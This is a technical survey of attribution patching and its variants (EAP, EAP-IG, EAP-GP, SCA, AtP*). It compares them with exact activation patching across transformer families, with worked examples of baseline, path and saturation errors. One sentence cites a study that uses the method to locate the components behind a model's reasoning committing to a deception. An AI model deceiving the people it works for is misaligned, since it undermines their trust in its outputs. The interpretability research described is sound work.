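# Validating attribution patching across transformer model families

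## What attribution patching estimates, and how transformer families differ

Attribution patching quickly estimates which internal parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, cause a given behaviour. The direct method is to change one part at a time, rerunning the model each time to see how the output changes. Attribution patching replaces these reruns with a single calculation of gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as each internal value changes slightly. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

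Attribution patching comes from a project at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022. Neel Nanda later wrote it up as unfinished work in *Attribution Patching*, crediting Chris Olah with suggesting gradient-based approximations. Syed, Rager and Conmy then applied it to the connections between a model's parts in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Nanda's tests used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, as did two of Syed and colleagues' three tasks. Researchers now use the same formula on newer models and for more serious purposes. *The Point of No Return* (2026), for instance, uses it to rank the parts of a model involved when its reasoning commits to a deception. The newer models differ from GPT-2 in several ways that could affect a gradient estimate.

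### Components, edges and circuits

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small) called the residual stream. At the start, the list encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

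A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to it, and the match between the query and the keys determines each position's weight. The head outputs the weighted sum of another set of vectors, called values. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size.

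A component is any part that receives its own score, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the input to a head in layer 9 is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every earlier head and MLP layer. A researcher can therefore change what one early component contributes to a later component's input and leave the rest of that input alone. The connection between the two components is called an edge. A circuit is a subset of components and edges said to produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph.

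### Measuring an exact effect

Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), and it has been the standard test case ever since. In this task, a sentence mentions two people and then names one of them again as the giver of something, and the model should complete it with the other person's name. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, but it uses a different measure. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, and the average probability of the right name was just 49%.

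To find the parts responsible, one needs a pair of prompts. Nanda's pair is:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary".
- Corrupted prompt: the same sentence with Mary as the giver, where the answer is "John".

The two prompts differ in a single token, so the model recognises English and predicts that a name should come next in both. The output metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which similarly cancels out anything that raises both names equally. On Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name.

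Activation patching then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activation of every component, meaning the numbers it outputs.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. At one chosen component, swap in the stored clean activation, and let all the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the logit difference in step 2 from the one in step 3. The result is the exact effect of that component.
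5. Go back to step 3 for the next component.

Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one, and patching a single head raises it from −3 to −1. The exact effect of that head is 2, a third of the gap between the corrupted and clean values. Nanda also patches the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, only the second mention of the giver has a large effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last position, where the model produces its answer. These results show roughly which positions hold the information about the names at each layer.

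In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) note that activation patching is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, and that there is little consensus on how to set it up. For example, one can patch corrupted activations into the clean run instead of the reverse, or patch in an average activation rather than one from a second prompt.

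"Exact" here means that the researcher carried out the intervention, not that the number captures everything a component does. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, including some that Wang and colleagues call backup name movers. These normally do little, and copy the right name to the output only when the heads that usually do so are disabled. A test that removes one head at a time can miss both the backup and part of the importance of the head it replaces. Attribution patching estimates the exact effect, so even an accurate estimate misses whatever the exact effect misses.

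### Estimating every effect at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching avoids this by treating the model as if it were linear near the corrupted prompt. Hold everything else fixed and think of the logit difference as a function of one component's activation. The gradient of that function at the corrupted activation is its slope there. If the slope stayed the same all the way to the clean activation, the change in the logit difference would be the distance times the slope:

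estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the metric at the corrupted activation

An activation is usually a vector, so the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing the products. To score a whole head, one also sums over token positions, as *The Point of No Return* does over all the tokens of a sentence.

Three passes through the model supply every term in this formula for every component. The clean and corrupted forward passes give the activations, and the backward pass gives the gradients. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer from the logit difference towards the input, so it has to compute the derivative with respect to each intermediate activation along the way. Attribution patching keeps these derivatives, which training uses only to compute the derivatives for the model's weights. The remaining multiplications and additions take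 almost no compute.

Attribution patching saves more compute on larger models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so exact patching takes 144 forward passes for each prompt pair, on top of the two unpatched runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers of 32 heads for Llama-3.1-8B, so exact patching takes 1,024 patched passes per pair, or 102,400 for 100 pairs. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair in either model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. The speed-up is therefore about 36-fold for GPT-2 small and 256-fold for Llama.

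Attribution patching has a larger speed advantage over activation patching when the components are smaller, because there are more of them to test. The same Llama model has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, or nearly 459,000 in total. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster for GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt and a separate score for each head at each position.

Edges are even more numerous. Between heads in different layers alone, GPT-2 small has 9,504 and Llama-3.1-8B has 507,904. Nanda's post already gives a formula for scoring edges, which Syed and colleagues turned into a procedure for finding circuits, edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge's score is the difference in the earlier component's output between the two prompts, times the gradient of the metric with respect to the later component's input. Syed and colleagues average this score over many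 prompt pairs, take the absolute value, rank the edges and keep the top k as the circuit. They patch corrupted activations into the clean run, so they compute the gradient on the clean prompt rather than the corrupted one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the benefit as needing a small constant number of passes, rather than a number that grows with the number of edges.

Nanda presented all this as a tool for exploration. A false alarm does little harm there, because the researcher can check the highest-scoring components with exact patching. A component that matters but scores near zero is much worse, since nobody will think to check it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the compute needed to patch every component exactly rises in proportion to the number of components and can be prohibitive for the largest models. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) add in *Correcting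 Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that verifying each estimate uses up the compute the method was meant to save. So users need some reason, in advance, to trust the scores on their model.

### Why the family might matter

A gradient describes the model near one point, but the patch moves an activation by a finite distance, and the slope may change along the way. Whether it does depends on the nonlinear functions the change passes through. Nanda lists five in a transformer: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the multiplication of those weights by the values, the nonlinear function in the MLP layers, the normalisation steps, and the final softmax over the logits.

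The attention softmax shows how large the error can get. With all other scores held fixed, the weight on one position is a sigmoid function of that position's score. If a patch moves the score enough to raise the weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the slope at the starting point gives an estimated change of 0.36, which is close enough to the true change of 0.40 for most purposes. But if the patch switches the connection from off to on, raising the weight from 0.0025 to 0.9975, the estimate is only 0.03 because the curve is almost flat at the start, while the true change is 0.995.

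In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied five model families and traced the main error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component, rather than to curvature at the component. If they are right, attribution patching could estimate a head's effect well in one model and poorly in another, even when the head does the same job in both, because the downstream components differ. Results from GPT-2 therefore may not carry over to other families.

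The table gives the differences that matter most for this question. A "sublayer" is the attention part or the MLP part of a layer.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Extra normalisation after each sublayer | no | no | no | yes |
| MLP layer | plain | plain | gated | gated |
| Attention | full | full | grouped: 4 query heads per key/value head | grouped: 2 query heads per key/value head |
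| Attention and MLP | in sequence | in parallel | in sequence | in sequence |
| Numbers | several digits can share a token | several digits can share a token | several digits can share a token | one token per digit |

**Normalisation.** Before a sublayer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's values and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both cases the divisor depends on the whole stream, so a patch that changes a large part of the stream also rescales the rest.

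*Gemma 2* (2024), the report on Google's open model family of that name, describes RMSNorm on both the input and the output of each sublayer. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives the algebra for the attention sublayer, which makes the consequence for patching clear. In GPT-2, the outputs of a layer's heads are added together, and each head's contribution to the stream doesn't depend on the other heads. Gemma 2 divides this sum by its own size before adding it to the stream, so changing one head rescales the contributions of all the other heads in the layer. The same paper describes Qwen, Alibaba's model family, as normalising the way Llama does. Qwen's MLP layers are also gated.

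**Gated MLPs.** A plain MLP layer passes one projection of its input through a nonlinear function. A gated one computes two projections, passes one through the function, and multiplies the result by the other. If a patch changes both factors, the change in their product is the sum of three terms: each factor's change times the other's old value, plus the product of the two changes. A gradient leaves out the third term and captures the first two only to the extent that the factors respond linearly to the patch.

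**Grouped-query attention.** In GPT-2, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each query head still has a separate output, so the model still has 1,024 head outputs to patch. But four heads share each set of keys and values, so patching "the value vector of head 5" also affects three other heads, which it would not in GPT-2. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on a model's parameters instead of its activations, had to divide the weights differently in Llama-3.1-8B than in the older Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own keys and values.

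**Parallel sublayers.** In most transformers, the MLP layer reads the residual stream after the attention heads in the same layer have added their output. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of research models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, in which the heads and the MLP layer read the same input in parallel. Pythia models therefore have no edge from a head to the MLP layer in its own layer, so a circuit that relies on such an edge in GPT-2 cannot exist in the same form in Pythia. The change from a patch also passes through fewer nonlinear steps in sequence, which might make the estimates more accurate, though this is a guess based on the architecture.

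Model families tokenise numbers differently, which affects the prompts but not the gradient. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, while the other tokenisers can merge several digits into one token. Patching needs the two prompts to line up position by position. Two arithmetic prompts that differ in one token for Llama may differ in two or three for Gemma, so the same pair can be a slightly different experiment in each model.

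Gemma 2 also alters the output metric directly, by replacing each final logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This barely changes small logits, but at a raw logit of 20 the slope is about 0.66 instead of 1. Equal changes to two names' raw logits can therefore change the capped logits by different amounts, so they no longer cancel exactly in the logit difference, and that cancellation is what makes the metric attractive.

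The successor model replaced this cap with a different normalisation inside the attention heads (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Llama similarly moved to grouped-query attention between its second-generation 13B model and its third-generation 8B model. Test results from one member of a family therefore may not hold for the next. There is also direct evidence that agreement with exact patching can vary by model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and found no significant correlation between the estimates and the exact effects in one of them, π0.5.

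## How the methods differ in baselines, activations and gradient points

Two researchers can run attribution patching on the same head of the same model and get very different scores. They may be estimating different exact effects, for instance because one replaces the head's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt while the other replaces it with an average activation. Or they may be estimating the same effect but taking the gradient at different points. Exact patching can show whose estimate is better only if both are estimating the same effect.

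A toy model with a single component shows how much each choice can matter. The component outputs one number, a, and the output metric is

M(a) = 10 · sigmoid(a) = 10 / (1 + e^(−a))

Suppose a component's activation a is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The metric is 9.98 on the clean prompt and 5.00 on the corrupted one, so patching the corrupted value into the clean run has an exact effect of −4.98. If we instead patch in the component's average over many prompts, say 3, the metric falls only to 9.53, an exact effect of −0.45. The component looks eleven times less important with the second baseline, even though neither effect contains any approximation error.

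Go back to the corrupted value of 0, where the exact effect is −4.98. The slope of M is about 0.025 at a = 6 and 2.5 at a = 0. Multiplying a slope by the distance of −6 gives an estimate, which depends heavily on where the slope comes from:

| Gradient taken at | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Clean end (a = 6) | −0.15 |
| Corrupted end (a = 0) | −15.0 |
| Both ends, averaged | −7.6 |
| Five midpoints along the path (a = 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8, 0.6) | −4.98 |

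A researcher using the clean-end gradient would discard a component that accounts for half of the metric, while the corrupted-end gradient makes the same component look three times as important as it is.

### What replaces the activation

Researchers use five main types of baseline.

| Baseline | Value patched in | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | The component's activation on a matched prompt | Every clean prompt needs a carefully matched partner |
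| Mean | The average activation over a set of prompts | No real prompt may produce this value |
| Zero | Zero | Often far outside the component's normal range |
| Noise | The activation with random noise added | The result depends on the amount of noise and on the draw |
| Learned ("optimal") | A constant vector trained to do as little damage as possible | Training a vector for every component is slow |

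*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, mostly uses corrupted prompts as baselines. One argument for them is that each component then only takes values it would really have on some input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue against zero baselines because an unnatural value can break the model even when the component is unimportant. Hanna and colleagues expected mean baselines to give similar results to corrupted prompts in practice, but Mueller and colleagues later found that circuits based on corrupted prompts scored better.

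The baselines also differ in how they treat a component whose output never changes. Replacing that output with its mean leaves it unchanged, so the exact effect is zero even if the model would fail without the component. A zero baseline includes this contribution, but it also changes the magnitude of the residual stream, so the next normalisation step rescales everything else in the stream.

The learned baseline comes from Li and Janson. In Mueller and colleagues' version, each component's vector starts at its mean activation. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector for up to 1,000 steps to minimise the model's prediction loss on the task with the component fixed at that vector. The exact effect is how much performance the model still loses when the best constant available replaces the component. Mueller and colleagues left out their two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, because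 the training takes so long.

Mueller and colleagues define eight kinds of corrupted prompt for IOI alone. In one of their clean prompts, Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers someone a nail, so the answer is "John". Changing the second "Nick" to "John" makes the answer "Nick". Changing it to "Bob" leaves no repeated name, so there is no right answer. Hanna and colleagues corrupted their IOI prompts in this second way, and GPT-2 small's mean logit difference fell from 3.80 to 0.03.

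A head's activation might depend only on whether any name is repeated, not on which one. Replacing "Nick" with "John" changes which name is repeated, so the head's activation stays the same and its exact effect is zero. Replacing "Nick" with "Bob" leaves no name repeated, so the activation changes and the effect may be large. Both results are correct for their own pair of prompts.

### Direction of patching and output metric

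In the toy model, patching the clean value into the corrupted run would simply reverse the sign of the effect. This symmetry fails once components interact. Suppose two components, a and b, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| | Patch corrupted a into the clean run | Patch clean a into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both components needed: M = a·b | −1 | 0 |
| Either one enough: M = a + b − a·b | 0 | +1 |

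Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run, while Syed and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues patch corrupted activations into the clean run. If a behaviour needs two components, removing one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough, removing one has no effect, as with the backup heads in the IOI circuit. The same component can therefore rank high in one study and near zero in another without an error in either.

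Zhang and Nanda drew attention to such choices in 2023. According to *Beyond Patching*, they found that changing the type of corruption changed which components appeared important, in ways that were hard to predict. They studied exact patching, so errors in a gradient estimate cannot explain this result. They recommended the logit difference as the metric, and Mueller and colleagues followed that recommendation.

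They also reported that metrics based on probability can hide components that work against the right answer. For example, suppose the model is choosing between two names and the logit difference on the corrupted prompt is −3, so the right name has a probability of 4.7%. Patching in a head that lowers the logit difference by 1 reduces the probability to 1.8%, a change of 2.9 percentage points. Patching in a head that raises it by 1 increases the probability to 11.9%, a change of 7.2 points. The two heads have equal and opposite effects on the logit difference, but the harmful one looks less than half as important when measured by probability.

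Hanna and colleagues still use probabilities for tasks with many right answers. One task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with any number above 41. They add up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtract those of the invalid ones. Summing logits in the same way would not make sense because they are not normalised.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually want one score per component or edge for a whole task, so they average over prompts. Suppose an edge raises the metric by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. Its average effect is 0, but its average absolute effect is 2. Syed and colleagues average first and then take the absolute value, so their method would exclude this edge. Taking absolute values first would keep it, but would also give a positive score to an edge that does nothing if its estimates are noisy, because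 errors in opposite directions would no longer cancel.

Averaging signed scores causes a further problem with mean baselines. If the mean comes from the same prompts, the differences between the mean and the individual activations sum to zero. A component whose gradient is the same on every prompt then gets an average score of zero, however much it matters on any one of them. Zero-mean random noise added directly to the activation causes the same problem.

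After averaging, researchers must still choose which edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, so their circuits include edges that make the model worse at the task. They point out that ranking by signed score would give a better-performing circuit but would leave out parts that suppress the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues rank by signed score to find a circuit that does the task well, and by absolute score to find one that behaves like the full model.

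### The gradient at one end: EAP

EAP scores the edge from an earlier component u to a later component v as

estimated effect = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · gradient of M with respect to the input of v, on the clean prompt

Hanna and colleagues use the gradient of a loss defined as −M, so a positive score in their results means that the edge supports the behaviour.

Scoring a component rather than an edge means taking the gradient with respect to the component's output. In models such as GPT-2, the input to each later component is a plain sum of earlier outputs, so by the chain rule a component's score equals the sum of its outgoing edges' scores, although exact effects do not add up this way. *Beyond Patching* instead sums the absolute values of the edge scores, which can give a very different ranking. For example, a component with two outgoing edges scored +3 and −3 gets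 0 from the plain sum and 6 from the sum of absolute values.

In the sigmoid example, EAP gives −0.15 because the metric is almost flat at the clean value. Some metrics are always flat there. One is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones and is popular because it works for any task. On the clean prompt, before any patch, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. EAP with this metric would therefore give every edge in every model a score of zero.

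Published formulas do not always make clear whether a method takes the gradient at the clean or the corrupted activation. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for EAP with the gradient at the corrupted activation, but its text and diagram put the gradient at the clean one. The two readings differ by a factor of 100 in the sigmoid example, so anyone comparing published scores should check the code.

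### The gradient along a path: two versions of EAP-IG

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 to measure the importance of a network's inputs, averages the slope along the straight line between two points instead of using the slope at one end. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this average times the distance between the points equals the exact change in the function's value. With enough points along the line, the estimate in the sigmoid example can be made as accurate as needed.

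A real model has thousands of components, so one also has to decide what moves along the line. EAP-IG-inputs, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, moves the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Mix the embeddings of the two prompts, for example one fifth clean and four fifths corrupted.
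3. Run the whole model on the mixture and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to every component's input.
4. Repeat with two fifths clean, three fifths clean and so on, ending with the clean prompt itself.
5. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference in u's output between the two prompts.

As a formula with m steps, where z is the clean prompt's embeddings and z′ the corrupted prompt's:

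estimated effect = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) Σ [gradient of M with respect to the input of v, with embeddings z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)], summed over k = 1, …, m

EAP-IG-activations comes from work by Marks and colleagues on circuits made of finer-grained features. It keeps the clean prompt as the input and mixes the clean and corrupted outputs of one layer at a time:

estimated effect = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) Σ [gradient of M with respect to the input of v, with u's layer set to its corrupted output + (k/m)(clean output − corrupted output)]

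EAP-IG-activations and EAP-IG-inputs can disagree even with unlimited steps. One example is again the metric M = a·b, with a and b in different layers and neither feeding into the other. Patching the corrupted a into the clean run changes M by exactly −1. The gradient with respect to a is b. EAP-IG-activations moves a while b stays at 1, so its score is −1. EAP-IG-inputs shifts activations throughout the model, so b also falls from 1 to 0. If b falls steadily, its average is 0.5 and the score is −0.5.

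EAP-IG-inputs therefore changes the quantity being estimated as well as the approximation. It splits the total change of −1 equally between a and b, giving each −0.5, whereas exact patching gives each −1. For M = a + b − a·b, where either component is enough, EAP-IG-inputs again gives each component −0.5, while exact patching gives both 0. So EAP-IG-inputs can detect redundant components that exact patching in this direction misses. That may help it find good circuits, but the difference will count as an error in any comparison with exact effects.

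EAP-IG-activations doesn't perfectly match exact patching either, because all the heads in a layer move together. If a and b were in the same layer, each would again get −0.5 for M = a·b. Hanna and colleagues also describe a third version, which they found in the code of Miller and colleagues' software library. It mixes each component's current output with its corrupted output, for all components at once, and takes as little compute as EAP-IG-inputs. But each component's current output already reflects the changes to earlier layers, so the gradient no longer comes from a model in which only one layer has moved.

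The choice of points along the line also affects the result. Hanna and colleagues' formula includes the clean end but not the corrupted end. With five steps in the sigmoid example, it gives −3.49, while midpoints give −4.98. Even with 20 steps, it gives only −4.60. Mueller and colleagues' printed formula includes both ends, which makes six points, but divides their sum by five, giving −6.49. Dividing by the wrong number scales all scores equally and so doesn't change their ranking, but choosing different points can.

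Hanna and colleagues settled on five steps after trying between 2 and 50 on three tasks. Circuits from three or more steps were about equally good, while two steps failed on the year-completion task. Five is surprisingly few, since Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. Hanna and colleagues offer two explanations. Finding a good circuit may not require accurate estimates, and a clean and a corrupted prompt are much closer together than, say, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. All of these tests used GPT-2 small, so a model with sharper nonlinearities might need more steps.

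| Method | What moves along the path | Passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | nothing | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG-inputs, 5 steps | the prompt's embeddings | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| EAP-IG-activations, 5 steps | one layer's outputs at a time | about 5 forward and 5 backward for each layer |

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, EAP-IG-inputs takes about four times as much compute as EAP at any model size. EAP-IG-activations needs more passes in deeper models. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, it takes the equivalent of about 180 forward passes, more than the 144 needed to patch every head exactly. In Llama-3.1-8B it takes about 480, compared with 1,024 for exact patching of every head. For edges, it still takes far less compute than exact patching, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting the MLP layers and the separate query, key and value inputs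 of each head.

### A path that follows the model: EAP-GP

Zhang and colleagues argue that a straight path wastes steps. For an edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They call these stretches saturated and designed EAP-GP to avoid them. The method starts at the clean activation.

1. Measure the squared distance between the model's output with the current activation and its output with the corrupted activation.
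2. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the activation.
3. Divide the gradient by its own length, and move the activation by that amount in the opposite direction, so that the output gets closer to the corrupted one as quickly as possible.
4. Repeat for k steps, and record the gradient of the loss at each point.
5. Average the recorded gradients and multiply by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

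In symbols, with γ for the current activation and g for the gradient from step 2:

new γ = γ − g / ‖g‖

score = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · average gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, over the k points

The mathematical case for EAP-GP's curved path is weaker than the case for a straight one. Flat stretches don't cause error in themselves, because the metric doesn't change there and an accurate average should include them. The theorem behind integrated gradients also no longer applies, because EAP-GP averages gradients along a curved path but multiplies the average by the straight-line difference. Adding steps may therefore not bring the score closer to the exact effect.

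The formula also does not guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation, because every step has a length of exactly 1, however far apart the two activations are. In the sigmoid example, five steps lead from 6 to 1 and give an estimate of −4.45, which is quite good. If the clean value were 12, five steps would only reach 7, where the metric is still flat. The estimate would then be −0.03 against an exact effect of −5.00, while five midpoints on the straight line would give −4.96.

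Even so, EAP-GP found better circuits in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges and replaced the values on the rest with corrupted ones. They measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remained.

| | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, IOI | 56.9% | 62.4% | 80.1% |
| Faithfulness, year completion | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
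| Running time, IOI | 12.6 s | 49.7 s | 232.5 s |

The formula moves one activation at a time, but judging by the running time, the code probably moves many together. A separate path for every component would take far more than five times as long as EAP-IG-inputs. If so, the gradients come from a different state of the model than the formula describes. Using more than five steps made some circuits worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the path becoming unstable near its end. They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and no other family, so a user of Llama or Gemma would have to check the step length and the number of steps again.

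### Scores without a corrupted prompt: Spectral Circuit Analysis

All of these methods need a baseline, but Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which *Beyond Patching* introduces, computes its scores without one. SCA also uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations.

1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each that keep the same type of answer.
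2. Compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the weights for each paraphrase, and average over the five. Parts of the gradient that depend on the wording should mostly cancel.
3. Divide the weights into blocks, with one attention block and one MLP block per layer. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the 100 averaged gradients.
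4. Multiply two numbers to score each head or MLP matrix. One is how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across examples, from 0 to 1. The other is how much of the leading directions lies in that unit's own weights, divided by its number of weights.

A head scores highly if the task loss is sensitive to its weights in a way that many examples share. The score does not estimate the effect of replacing the head's output, so there is no exact effect to check it against. Both factors in the score are non-negative, so it cannot distinguish a head that helps from one that hurts.

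SCA still needs some contrast because its loss is a difference between a right and a wrong answer, and someone has to choose the wrong answer. The authors also used corrupted prompts to evaluate the rankings. They patched the top-ranked heads together and measured how quickly the gap between the clean and corrupted results closed as they added heads. The direction of patching is unclear. Their definition restores clean activations in the corrupted run, but their figure captions describe putting corrupted activations into the clean run.

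In GPT-2 small, SCA was roughly level with or ahead of EAP and two forms of EAP-IG-inputs on nine of twelve tasks. On the other three, which involve gendered pronouns, prices and people's professions, SCA needed about 20 to 40 heads to close 80% of the gap, while EAP-IG-inputs needed 5 to 15.

SCA did less well in Pythia-160M, where it was comparable on six of the twelve tasks. On three others, all involving gender or professions, it made quick progress with the first few heads and then stalled. Its curve was erratic on a task about coloured objects. The remaining two tasks, which require a larger number, were uninformative for every method. The gap between the clean and corrupted results was so small that dividing by it produced scores far outside the 0 to 1 range, even for random rankings.

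The authors attribute the stalling to noisier gradients in Pythia. They measured how often the gradient of each weight had the same sign across the five paraphrases. Around 80% of Pythia's weights clustered near 0.38 on this measure, close to the 0.375 that random signs would give. The problem arose even though Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small.

The methods can also be checked against the 26 known heads of the IOI circuit. The top ten heads ranked by SCA and by EAP-IG-inputs all belonged to the circuit, though SCA averaged 9.3 out of ten over three repeated runs. Further down its ranking, SCA missed heads that detect repeated names, which EAP found. SCA's average precision was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.18.

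There is good evidence that the decomposition in step 3 helps. On GPT-2 small, ranking heads by the size of the same gradients, or by how consistently they pointed in one direction, worked less well than SCA. The evidence that paraphrasing helps is weaker. If averaging over paraphrases removes noise, more paraphrases should help, but average precision on IOI was 0.68 with two and 0.65 with fifteen.

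SCA would need changes to work on a model like Llama-3.1-8B. It assumes that each head has its own value weights, but in Llama four heads share one set, so it is unclear which head to attribute them to. SCA also stores 100 gradients for every weight it analyses, which takes about 34 gigabytes of memory for GPT-2 small. Llama-3.1-8B has about 6.3 billion corresponding weights, and their gradients would take about 2.5 terabytes.

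## Mathematical analysis of the errors, and the corrections it suggests

The formulas for a transformer's nonlinear functions are public, so researchers can work out where the slope of the metric changes and try to correct the resulting errors. Some corrections bring the estimate closer to the exact effect. Others, such as EAP-IG-inputs, change which effect the method estimates, for example from the effect of patching one component to that of patching several together. They can therefore look inaccurate when compared with exact patching.

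### Saturated attention

In an earlier example, a patch raised an attention weight from 0.0025 to 0.9975, while the gradient predicted a change of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of error makes attribution patching miss important components. They gave Pythia-12B a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, and used one about Beijing and China as the corrupted version. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, which feed directly into the attention softmax, and patching them changed the attention weights a lot.

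The improved method, AtP*, computes the softmax step exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it.

1. Run both prompts. Store the corrupted query, the clean keys and the clean attention weights.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the attention weights that a real patch would produce.
3. Subtract the clean attention weights.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, and sum over positions.

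estimated effect = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · gradient of M with respect to the attention weights

In the example, the estimate now includes the full change of 0.995. Any remaining error comes from how the model processes the head's output.

Keys are harder to correct than queries because every later position can attend to the same key. Recomputing the softmax for every key-query pair would take compute that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that when one score changes, the weights on the other positions keep their proportions. Suppose a query gives weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 to three positions, and patching the first key lowers its weight to 0.2. The other two positions share the remaining 0.8 in the same 3:1 ratio, so their weights become 0.6 and 0.2. The method therefore only has to compute the new weight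 at the patched position, which is a sigmoid of that position's score. The query and key corrections together take less compute than two forward passes.

A similar fix works for an edge into an MLP neuron. One estimates the change in the neuron's input, applies the real activation function to get the change in its output, and multiplies that change by the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues tested only Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key, so the correction for keys has to add up the changes in all four heads. Code that assumes one key per head could leave out three of those changes.

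### Attention spread over similar positions

The same softmax causes a different problem, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering the score of one position moves its weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same.

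The formula for the gradient makes the problem clear. Let s_k be the attention weight on position k, and g_k the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. Raising the score of position j increases its own weight at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and reduces each other weight at the rate s_j·s_k. Multiplying each change by its g and adding them up gives

gradient with respect to the score of j = s_j · Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over the other positions k

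A term in this sum is small if position k has little weight or if g_k is close to g_j. If all the heavily weighted positions have similar values of g, the gradient is nearly zero, however important the head is.

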